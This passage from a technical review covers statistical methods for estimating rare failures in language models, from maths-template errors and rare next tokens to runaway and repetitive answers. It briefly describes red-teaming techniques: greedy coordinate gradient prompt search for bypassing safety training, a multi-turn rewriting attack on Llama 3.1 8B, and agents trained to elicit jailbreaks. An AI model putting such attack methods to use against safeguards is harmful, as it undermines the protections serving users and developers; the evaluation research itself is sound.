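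### Savings and estimated rates

Kim and colleagues define the saving as the number of votes random sampling needs, divided by the number their method needs for a confidence interval of the same width. The table shows the estimated failure rates with 16 answers per vote, and the savings in brackets, for λ = 0.1.

| Template | Qwen | gpt-oss | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.0614% (16×) | 0.0254% (3.8×) | 0.0328% (5.3×) |
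| Fog | 0.0216% (5.3×) | no failures | no failures |
| Dice | 7.21% (1.9×) | 2.55% (2.7×) | 0.335% (11×) |
| Hobbies | 0.929% (1.8×) | no failures | no failures |
| Popcorn | 4.47% (1.2×) | 0.371% (1.9×) | 2.59% (1.0×) |
| Sugar | 0.0203% (6.9×) | no failures | no failures |
| Harvest | 0.308% (17×) | no failures | 0.0953% (156×) |
| Juggling | 0.114% (11×) | 0.0517% (2.8×) | no failures |
| Eggs | no failures | 0.161% (4.4×) | no failures |

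The saving of 156 times is exceptional. The next largest is 17 times, and the median is 4.4 times. Even for Gemini's harvest problems, the saving was only 1.06 times with 4 answers per vote, because stray mistakes then caused most of the failures.

Kim and colleagues also chose the best settings after seeing the results. They tried many sample sizes and kept only those for which about 99 of 100 repeated confidence intervals contained the true rate, which they knew from a billion random draws. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't choose settings this way.

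The templates are small enough to test in full. The 156-fold saving applies at a relative error of 0.32%, which would take about 100 million votes with random sampling and about 650,000 with the method. A developer could instead hold one vote on each of the 100,000 problems, then repeat the vote only on problems where some answers were wrong. Small templates are useful for checking the method, but the method would save more work on templates too large to test in full.

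On the fish template, all three models exceed 99.9% accuracy, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this difference. The difference doesn't show that gpt-oss is more reliable in general, because gpt-oss fails on 0.161% of the egg problems and Qwen fails on none. The study's title refers to "five nines", which would mean one failure in 100,000, but the lowest nonzero failure rate in the table is about one in 5,000.

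Part of the gap between Qwen and gpt-oss may come from the way Kim and colleagues saved computing time. They stored 16 answers per problem for Qwen, 40 for gpt-oss and 32 for Gemini, then drew the answers for each vote from this pool with replacement. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 20% of the time. A vote with 16 fresh answers fails 0.7% of the time. Drawing the 16 answers from a pool of 40 raises this to 2.0% on average, and a pool of 16 raises it to 4.2%, because a small pool may by chance contain too many wrong answers. The method therefore probably overstates Qwen's rate more than the others'. The size of this effect depends on how many problems are borderline.

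Kim and colleagues excluded from their comparison of savings nine model-template pairs in which the full run of about 100,000 problems produced no failures. For these pairs, they give an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on a million draws. That limit is somewhat too low because they count repeated draws from the stored answers as new evidence. A rare-event method would be most useful for these pairs, but the algorithm has no failures to learn from.

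Precise rates on nine templates are weak evidence about maths problems in general. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 templates with 20 problems each. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the squared standard error of a model's score. Adding more problems per template could reduce the standard error by at most 3.4%, but halving it would take about 400 templates.

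School maths is also only a small part of what people ask language models, and these problems are unusual even for school maths. For example, one involves a dolphin 2,090 feet long. The uniform distribution makes the calculation exact, but it doesn't describe how often users ask such questions.

### Counting losses between two models

The same design could measure capability damage if it took a vote over each model's answers to the same problem and counted only losses, where the base model is right and the modified model is wrong. This need not double the compute, because the base model only has to answer the problems that the modified model got wrong. The proposal must be fitted only to losses, or it will move towards problems that both models get wrong. Losses are rarer than wrong answers from the modified model, so more rounds would contain nothing to fit to. In those rounds, the drop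 in the share of correct answers from the base model to the modified one could serve as a graded score.

Chance would again cause some apparent losses. If Gemini's vote fails half the time on every problem with 35 × 43, an unchanged copy of the model would seem to lose 0.046% of the template's problems, which is half its total failure rate.

Kim and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on the problems their method finds. A paired test on other templates could then show whether the fine-tuning had caused damage elsewhere.

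No published study appears to have estimated losses between a base and a modified model with a proposal fitted to template problems. Some studies have compared the two models on generated problems without a fitted proposal. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to predict which storey of a steel frame deforms most. They gave the same generated questions, typically 150 per test, to the model before and after each round of training, and their statistical test used only the questions on which the two versions differed. In one run with a high learning rate, accuracy on the kind of frame the model had already learned fell from 88.7% to 40.7%. Random sampling easily detects damage this large, but by the rule of three, 150 questions without a loss would still be compatible with a loss rate as high as 2%.

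*AgentLTL* (2026) compares a base and a fine-tuned tool-using model on each template. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on thirteen templates but lowered it on one that required nested loops. The base model had passed that one with very short runs that broke no rule but never carried out the loops, while the fine-tuned model attempted the loops and failed. An apparent loss can therefore come from a judge that wrongly passed the base model.

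Kübler and colleagues pair answers on standard benchmarks, but one of their tests would also suit templates. It picks the task with the strongest evidence of a drop in accuracy and corrects for having picked it. For a Llama model with 8-bit weights, the test on all tasks pooled found no significant drop (p = 0.21), while the test on the worst task found a significant one (p = 0.014). With templates in place of tasks, the worst-task test could detect damage limited to one template, as long as losses there outnumbered gains.

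## Rare next tokens in small language models

Each of the problem templates produces only about 100,000 cases, few enough to test in full. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the first controlled test on prompts too numerous to list. The researchers picked a token, such as "tree", and estimated how often a random prompt makes a small model choose it as the next token. This event is harmless, but a program can check for it without error, and the models are small enough for the researchers to measure its true rate.

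### A benchmark with known rates

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest one. For a target token t, the quantity to estimate is

p(t) = Pr[t has the highest logit], with the prompt x drawn from P.

The three models have one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. All the randomness comes from the prompt, which is drawn from one of eight reference distributions. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another produces random pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation.

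In every distribution, the token at each position is independent of the others, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its token probabilities. This makes importance weights easy to calculate. The prompts don't resemble normal text, though. One from the English distribution begins "ating. is invent School not found from".

To measure the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each distribution. They then selected 256 target tokens per distribution with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was limited to the compute of about 65,000 model runs per token. In 65,000 random prompts, a token with a rate of 10^-5 has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and a token with a rate of 10^-7 has a 0.7% chance. The "true" rates are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, because a token with a rate of 10^-9 appears only about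 four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives its measured rate a relative error of 48%.

### Searching for prompts

Two of the methods use importance sampling, with a proposal that favours prompts likely to produce the target. The simpler one, independent token gradient importance sampling, adjusts each position separately:

new probability of token v at position i ∝ P_i(v) × exp(s_i(v)/T).

P_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i. The score s_i(v) estimates how much placing v at position i would raise the target's logit. The method calculates this score from gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in the input, and averages it over prompts from the current proposal. The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from P.

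Suppose a position holds one of 16 equally likely tokens, and one of them has a score of 2T while the others have a score of zero. The proposal raises that token's probability from 6% to 33%, because exp(2) is 7.4 and 7.4/(7.4 + 15) is 0.33. Whenever the proposal draws this token, the importance weight is multiplied by 0.0625/0.33, or 0.19, to compensate.

This proposal has the same weakness as the slot-by-slot proposal for maths problems. If the target wins only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no single token raises its logit much on average, so the method learns nothing useful. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, therefore scores whole prompts:

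q(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(target's logit on x / T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through prompts. At each step, it does the following:

1. Choose a random position in the current prompt.
2. Use the gradient to propose a replacement token that is likely to raise the target's logit.
3. Accept or reject the replacement by a rule that makes the walk visit each prompt in proportion to q(x) in the long run.

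The second step comes from greedy coordinate gradient, a technique for finding prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The formula gives q(x) only up to a constant factor, and the method must also estimate that factor to calculate the weights.

Both searches need to find prompts on which the target token scores highest. If none of the sampled prompts produces it, the estimate is exactly zero. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, gives an example where finding such a prompt is practically impossible: a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to be hard to reverse. The probability of a chosen output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

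### Recombining activations

The other two methods run the model on random prompts and extrapolate from its activations, the internal numbers it computes before the logits. So they don't need a prompt that produces the target.

The simplest version records the target's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any token. It fits a normal distribution to the margins and calculates how often the margin would reach zero. If the average margin is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations away, and the estimate is 10^-9. Hilton (2025) explained in the talk *Low probability estimation* that this works poorly because a normal distribution that fits the bulk of the data doesn't fit its tails, and only the tails matter here.

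The better version assumes that parts of the model's computation are independent. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much this assumption can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. About 3 million samples are enough for a rough estimate of the three probabilities. If the events are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is their product, 10^-18, and observing it directly would take about 10^18 samples. But if the three events always happen together, the true probability is 10^-6, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

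Wu and Hilton's version, called quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activation from which it calculates the logits, a list of 512 numbers.
2. Rescale and rotate these activations so that all coordinates have the same spread and no two are correlated. This step is known as whitening.
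3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates for which the target wins, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along this direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations, and calculate the share for which the target wins.

The 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the random prompts used to measure the true rates. For each remainder, the parts that make the target the most likely token form a continuous range, so the program can count them with a sorted list instead of checking every combination.

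Whitening removes the correlation between the parts, but they can still be dependent. Suppose the target wins only when both the part and the remainder are among their most extreme 1 in 10,000 values. If the two are independent, this happens once in 100 million prompts. If an extreme part never occurs with an extreme remainder, the target never wins, yet the correlation between the two may still be almost zero. The method would estimate a probability of 10^-8 in both cases.

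### The first ranking

Wu and Hilton found that both prompt searches beat recombination, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. The independent-token search did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this difference to the larger models' more complex responses to combinations of tokens.

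The centre had hoped that methods based on a model's internals would do better than searching for inputs. A reply in the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls the paper a negative, though inconclusive, result for that agenda. However, the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers scored the estimates.

They used the Itakura–Saito loss,

loss = true rate/estimate − ln(true rate/estimate) − 1,

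which is zero for a perfect estimate. Ordinary squared error would be useless here because an estimate of zero for a token with a rate of 10^-9 would cost only 10^-18. The Itakura–Saito loss depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so an estimate that is ten times too low costs the same for a rare token as for a common one. It penalises underestimates more heavily: ten times too low costs 6.7, and ten times too high costs 1.4. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the prompt searches often returned zero.

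Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss against the true rates. They scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. An estimate of zero becomes b, which the fit can set to a typical rate for tokens where the method fails. For example, if a search returns zero for every token rarer than 10^-8, the adjusted estimate might be 4 × 10^-9, which looks accurate even though the search found nothing.

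A developer testing a new model could not make this adjustment, because it requires the true rates, which the developer is trying to estimate. The adjusted scores still show that the prompt searches and recombination can distinguish rarer tokens from more common ones, since both did better than a constant estimate. The original estimates may still have been far from the true rates.

### A finite price for zero

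Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. They introduced a family of losses that give a large but finite penalty to an estimate of zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the relative penalty for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor give almost the same loss, about 59 for a factor of 1,000. At α = 2, the formula is nearly identical to the Itakura–Saito loss, and an estimate 1,000 times too high gives a loss of about 6, while one 1,000 times too low gives a loss of nearly 1,000.

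The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last column is Parulekar and Liu's own method, which uses multilevel splitting on activations.

| Penalty | Model | Independent-token search | Random walk | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
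| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

Recombination now beats both prompt searches on average, which reverses the 2024 ranking. The main reason is that the searches often return zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published code for recombination, which improved its results. The size of the gap depends partly on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. With the value used for the upper half of the table, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a token with a rate of 10^-9 and about 330 for one with a rate of 10^-7. Changing ε over four orders of magnitude changed the searches' losses considerably, but splitting still had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models at α = 1.5.

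The choice between recombination and splitting depends on which errors matter more. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are thousands of times too low. At α = 2, a few of these underestimates are enough to make splitting perform worse than recombination. A developer deciding whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release might prefer recombination's overestimates, while one with limited time to investigate warnings might prefer splitting.

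None of these methods gives reliable absolute rates. At α = 1.5, an average loss of 17 is equivalent to being off by a factor of about 110, and an average loss of 67 to a factor of about 1,300. Guessing 10^-7 for every token, without using the models, would never be off by more than a factor of 100, so the loss would be at most 16.2, lower than every average in the upper half of the table. At α = 2, guessing 10^-6 would give a loss of at most 6.7, lower than every average in the lower half. These guesses rely on knowing that all the true rates lie between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which a developer wouldn't know, but a method that works should still beat them.

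### Splitting in activation space

Multilevel splitting, which Norden and colleagues used on simulated traffic, needs a graded score and a way to make small random changes. Text makes the second requirement difficult, because replacing one token can change the model's behaviour abruptly. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply the changes to the activation, where the numbers vary continuously:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts, record an activation from the end of each run and whiten the results.
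2. Choose a prior, which is a formula for how probable each activation is. The default treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more likely.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the target wins when the score is above zero.
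4. Run rounds of splitting as in the driving tests, keeping the top-scoring 40% or so each time, until the threshold reaches zero. In each round, move every activation by 900 small random steps that tend towards more probable activations under the prior.

Estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4^23 is roughly 10^-9. Splitting can produce an estimate for tokens on which the prompt searches return zero, because the score guides it long before the target token becomes the model's top prediction.

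Splitting's advantage over recombination is clearest for rare tokens. For tokens with rates between about 1 and 5 in 100 million, splitting's average loss at α = 1.5 was 12 to 21, compared with 45 to 73 for recombination. For tokens more common than about 5 in 10 million, recombination did better on the two-layer and four-layer models. The near tie on the two-layer model comes from one distribution, hexadecimal characters, where splitting had a loss of 273. Without that distribution, the averages would be 19 for splitting and 52 for recombination.

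The methods used different amounts of computing time in this comparison. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 1.3 seconds with recombination, 72 seconds with the independent-token search, 132 seconds with the random walk and 408 seconds with splitting. Splitting also did over 100 times as much arithmetic as the independent-token search. If the independent-token search used its full budget of 65,536 model runs, splitting did about as much arithmetic for one token as running the model on 8 million random prompts.

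Splitting may be worth that effort for a single token with a rate of 10^-8, because 8 million random prompts would probably never produce it. But the same random prompts can be used for every target token, while splitting must be rerun for each. Running it on all 256 tokens in a distribution takes about as much arithmetic as 2 billion random prompts, nearly half the number used to establish the true rates. With 2 billion prompts, a token with a rate of 10^-8 would appear about 20 times, which gives a relative error of 22%. Splitting therefore makes much more sense for a few specific outputs than for a survey of everything a model might do.

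### A probability under the fitted prior

Splitting estimates the probability that the target token ranks first when the activation is drawn from the prior, while the benchmark concerns activations from random prompts. The two probabilities are equal only if the prior is accurate in the extreme region where the target ranks first. The 65,536 recorded activations contain almost no information about an event with a probability of 10^-8, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the prior.

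Parulekar and Liu tested how much this shape matters on the two-layer model, using 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution. They counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Prior | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tails) | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
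| Normal distribution | 11 of 12 |

A different prior with 5 degrees of freedom, under which extreme values tend to occur in several coordinates together, also reduced the count to zero. On two other distributions, the choice of prior made little difference. A developer who did not know the true rates could not tell which case applied.

Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the error either. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on each of 264 target tokens. The five estimates for a token typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 or less, but the errors varied between tokens by factors of 5 to more than 1,000. The close agreement is misleading, like the small apparent error in the gust example, where importance sampling missed every crash on one side.

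Real prompts could make the mismatch worse because they include code, conversation and several languages, which may produce separate clusters of activations that a single smooth prior fits poorly. There may also be no possible prompt that produces a given extreme activation. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs checking on actual inputs, not as safety guarantees.

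Activation methods have one practical advantage for real text because they need only a sample of prompts, such as a log of user questions. Importance sampling also needs the probability of each prompt under P. A developer could fit a prior to the logged prompts and compare its estimates with counted rates for outputs common enough to count. Good agreement would be encouraging but would not establish that the prior is accurate for outputs a thousand times rarer. Activation methods also do not supply a prompt that reproduces the problem, whereas a successful prompt search does.

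### Estimates without samples

After the language model experiments, the Alignment Research Center moved to simpler networks, where it hoped to calculate rare probabilities from the weights alone. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method tracks the means, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations from one layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network.

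In one test, the method estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as evaluating 5,695 random inputs. For probabilities near 2 in a million, the relative error was below 30%. Random sampling with the same budget would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The method's guarantees don't extend to trained networks, including fine-tuned and unlearned language models, whose weights have structure that the calculation ignores.

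### Comparing two models on the same prompt

The benchmark tests one model at a time, but the random walk could be adapted to look for changes between a base model and a modified one. Suppose the developer wants the probability that the base model picks token A and the modified model picks token B. Both models would run on each prompt, and the score would be the smaller of A's lead over all other tokens in the base model and B's lead in the modified model. The score is above zero only when both conditions hold. The search could still return an estimate of zero if such prompts are rare enough.

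Splitting would need a prior over pairs of activations, one from each model on the same prompt. Two versions of one model usually respond alike, so most prompts that push the base model towards A also push the modified model towards A. Whitening the paired activations would remove their correlation, but they could still depend on each other in the tails. A prior that treated the whitened coordinates as independent might then combine activations that no single prompt produces, making the models appear to disagree far more than they do.

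## Random prompts: estimating runaway and repetitive answers

Parulekar and Liu's splitting method needs a model's activations, which users of a commercial model's public interface can't see. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation, the form of splitting used in structural engineering, to models accessible only through prompts and answers. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates how often a random prompt leads to one of two failures.

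One failure is a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is heavy repetition, which they measure by

repetition = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄.

D₂ is the number of distinct token pairs in the answer divided by the total number of pairs, and D₃ and D₄ are the same ratio for runs of three and four tokens. An answer that never repeats a pair has a repetition of 0. If only a fifth of an answer's pairs, triples and quadruples are distinct, its repetition is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, just above the failure threshold of 0.99. Runaway and repetitive answers both waste computing time, and a short program can score both on a continuous scale.

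### From a random vector to a prompt

RARETRAP makes splitting's small random changes to a list of 200 numbers instead of to the text, and builds the prompt from that list. It borrows a vocabulary from a second language model, the surrogate. Like every language model, the surrogate stores each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
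2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate z by a matrix Rᵢ that belongs to that position.
3. Convert the result into a point among the surrogate's embeddings: eᵢ = μ + C^(1/2) Q Rᵢ z. Here μ is the average embedding, Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and C^(1/2) stretches them to follow the spread of the real embeddings.
4. Replace each point with the token whose embedding is nearest.
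5. Join the 40 tokens into a text and send it to the model under test.

Eshra and colleagues draw Q and the rotations at random once and then keep them fixed, so z determines the prompt and, with greedy decoding, the answer. The probability of a prompt is the probability that z falls in the region that rounds to it. In one dimension, with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, every number between 0.5 and 2 rounds to the middle token, which therefore has a probability of 29%. Subset simulation only requires samples from the distribution, so nobody has to calculate these probabilities for real prompts.

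The resulting prompts are strings of characters from many scripts, with no clear request. Their tokens are also not a typical random sample. If embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the formula keeps on average 200/4,096, or about 5%, of their variance, so the points lie close to the average embedding. This should favour tokens whose embeddings are near that average. Eshra and colleagues left other scales for future work.

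### Recomputing one estimate

One test measured repetition in Qwen3-14B, with the model's own embeddings as the surrogate. The 100 most repetitive answers to the first 1,000 random prompts had a repetition of at least 0.382. Each of those 100 prompts started a Markov chain with nine further steps. Each step changed the 200 numbers slightly, and the change was rejected if it took the repetition below 0.382.

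This gave a second set of 1,000 answers, from which the algorithm set the next threshold at 0.566, and a third set put it at 0.646. In the fourth set, 410 of the 1,000 answers had a repetition of at least 0.99. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 4.1 × 10^-4,

and it took 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 evaluations. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced only 1.5 failures on average.

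Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with Monte Carlo sampling in four configurations, two for each failure, and ran RARETRAP five times in each. In every configuration, the average of the five runs was within the 95% interval from Monte Carlo sampling, as were most single runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

Their other results suggest that a single run can be off by a factor of about two. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, they estimated that 0.39% of prompts make Qwen3-14B write at least 20,000 tokens. When they raised the threshold to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose to 0.76%. The true rate cannot rise with the threshold, because every answer that reaches 32,768 tokens also reaches 20,000. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, raising the threshold from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens raised the estimate from 0.93% to 1.5%. These differences are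 sampling error unless the two runs used different random matrices.

### How the surrogate changes the estimate

The surrogate determines which prompts are likely, and changing it can change the estimate enormously:

| Model under test | Failure | Estimate with one surrogate | Estimate with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Runaway | 54.5% (own embeddings) | 0.93% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 4.96% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.088% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
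| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | 0.041% (own embeddings) | 0.61% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Mistral-7B | Runaway | 1.9% (own embeddings) | 9.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3-14B | Runaway | 0.33% (own embeddings) | 0.39% (Qwen3-0.6B) |

Eshra and colleagues report an effect of up to two orders of magnitude. The largest change in their results is a factor of 59, for Nemotron-Nano-9B. They say that the two estimates for Qwen3-14B nearly coincide and that this model shares its vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B. The estimates do nearly coincide for runaway answers, but the model's two repetition rates differ by a factor of 15.

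These numbers can all be correct, because each surrogate defines a different distribution and so a different probability. Users' questions resemble neither distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their results, which they call "controlled reference measures", as rates in deployment.

The surrogate and the map both affect answer length. Two runs used the same surrogate and the same 100 random vectors but different maps. With the map based on Nemotron-Nano-9B's own embeddings, at least half of the answers reached the length limit. With a plain random projection that ignores the spread of the embeddings, 95% of the answers had no more than 843 tokens.

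A fixed surrogate lets developers compare models on identical prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated rate of runaway answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received. But the size of the difference between two models depends on the surrogate and the prompt length. Qwen3.8-27B's rate was 55 times Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's with one surrogate and 13 times with another. Lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 positions lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 1.0% to 0.086% and raised a DeepSeek model's rate from 13.5% to 26%, so the ratio between them grew from about 14 to about 300.

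A developer could use the same design to look for damage from fine-tuning or unlearning. They would give the base and modified models the prompt built from each z, and the score would be the modified model's repetition minus the base model's. Some unlearned models do repeat themselves, such as the one that answered a question about mushrooms by repeating "here". But the only good answer to a meaningless string is to ask what the user meant, so these prompts could reveal that a model has become worse at finishing an answer, but not that it has lost knowledge of a subject such as tax law.

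### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models for runaway answers, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

| Model and reasoning effort | Length threshold | Estimated rate | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |

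Both services sampled their answers, so these rates reflect randomness in the answers as well as the prompts. In nearly every runaway case, GPT-5.4 used up its budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude, and still blocked about 30% in the last set. The gap between the two models therefore partly reflects the filter and the different effort settings, not just how well each model stops.

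The failing answers from the open-weight models show that a model can write a good reply and still not finish. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification, labelled it as final, then kept revising and relabelling it until it reached the limit. A DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and should stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens. But one answer from GPT-OSS-20B crossed the repetition threshold after only 636 tokens and ended with a sensible request for clarification, so the judge would be wrong to count it as a severe waste of computing time.

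### When rounding produces ties

Subset simulation assumes that exactly a tenth of the answers reach each new threshold. This is easy to arrange with continuous scores, but rounding breaks the assumption in RARETRAP because many vectors z round to the same prompt and so produce the same answer. Different prompts can also produce answers of the same length.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 answers are longer than 275 tokens and another 240 have exactly 275. The hundredth-longest answer then has 275 tokens, which becomes the threshold. Since 300 answers reach it, the correct factor for this round is 0.3. The formula multiplies by 0.1 instead, which makes the final estimate three times too low.

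A threshold can even stay the same from one step to the next. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts for Qwen3-14B from 100 numbers instead of 200, using the model's own embeddings, the length thresholds were 275, 275, 312, 569 and 626 tokens. Every answer in the second set already had at least 275 tokens, so the true factor for the repeated threshold is 1, and using 0.1 makes the estimate ten times too low. They gave no probability for this configuration.

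Counting the answers that reach the threshold would correct the factor, but the published version of RARETRAP does not do this. Counting them also wouldn't help a chain whose small steps keep rounding to the same prompt, because the chain would still collect copies of one answer.

### Learning the score from examples

Length and repetition are easy to calculate, but no simple formula measures how close an answer came to helping someone build a weapon. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a graded score from labelled failures and normal cases. A neural network turns each case into an embedding, and a formula called a ruler measures how close a new embedding is to the failures. One ruler measures how far the new case lies along the line from the average normal case to the average failure. Subset simulation then raises the threshold on this score round by round.

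SCARCE comes with a guarantee about the estimate P̂ of the true probability P. If no round overstates its share on average, the expected value of P̂/P is at most 1. A ratio that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 in no more than 5% of runs. Ville's inequality, a result about such sequences, extends this limit to all rounds together, so it also holds if the researcher stops early. With 95% confidence,

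P̂ ≤ 20 × P, or equivalently P ≥ P̂/20.

An estimate of 10^-4 therefore implies a true probability of at least 5 × 10^-6. To show that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper limit on P, and the guarantee does not provide one. One passage in the paper calls the reported probability itself a valid upper bound, but that does not follow from the inequality.

The guarantee also requires the Markov chains to have converged to the right distribution. In the intermediate rounds, the true share must be at least as large as the fixed factor the method uses, such as 0.1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the thresholds can occur in either direction. Ties like those in RARETRAP satisfy the condition on the share, since 0.3 is above 0.1, so the guarantee can hold even when the estimate is far too low.

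Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a network that classifies handwritten digits, to estimate how often random changes to an image alter the answer. Across 100 images, the reference rate was 0.403%, and the five best rulers gave 0.402% to 0.403%. Ordinary subset simulation gave 0.96%, and its average error was 400 to 500 times larger than SCARCE's. Wang and colleagues attribute this error to a badly set threshold, so ordinary subset simulation is a weak baseline here. SCARCE also needed 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, while the Monte Carlo reference used a million.

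In the language model test, one model attacked Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting its requests over up to 20 turns. Llama Guard judged the answers, and its activations served as embeddings. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in 1,000, to make the event rare. The best ruler's average error was 2.6%, well within the reference rate's uncertainty of about 28%. But the multiplication doesn't make the event hard to sample, because a developer could count successful attacks directly and multiply their rate by the same share.

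The learned score also picks out a slightly different set of answers from the judge, so Wang and colleagues correct for the mismatch:

failure probability = probability of a high score × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that get a high score. If 2% of answers score high, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the failure probability is 1.6%. When the researchers switched to a greedy coordinate gradient attack, correcting with the old precision and recall made the estimate about 42% too low. Recalculating both from labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%. However, a representative labelled sample would give the failure rate without simulation.

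### Natural prompts and a lower bound

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searches for failures using prompts that a person might write. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, Transluce's 2025 work used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. It tested the agents on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

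If the behaviour appears in one answer out of 100,000, the agent almost never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann described the solution in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*: take the answers from a separate proposal model instead. For a prompt x and an answer y from the proposal q, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes a reward with two parts, a score for the behaviour and a correction for how likely the tested model p is to give that answer:

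reward = S(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x).

If S is the logarithm of a grade between 0 and 1, the average reward can't exceed the logarithm of the tested model's own average grade on that prompt, because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Transluce calls this a propensity bound.

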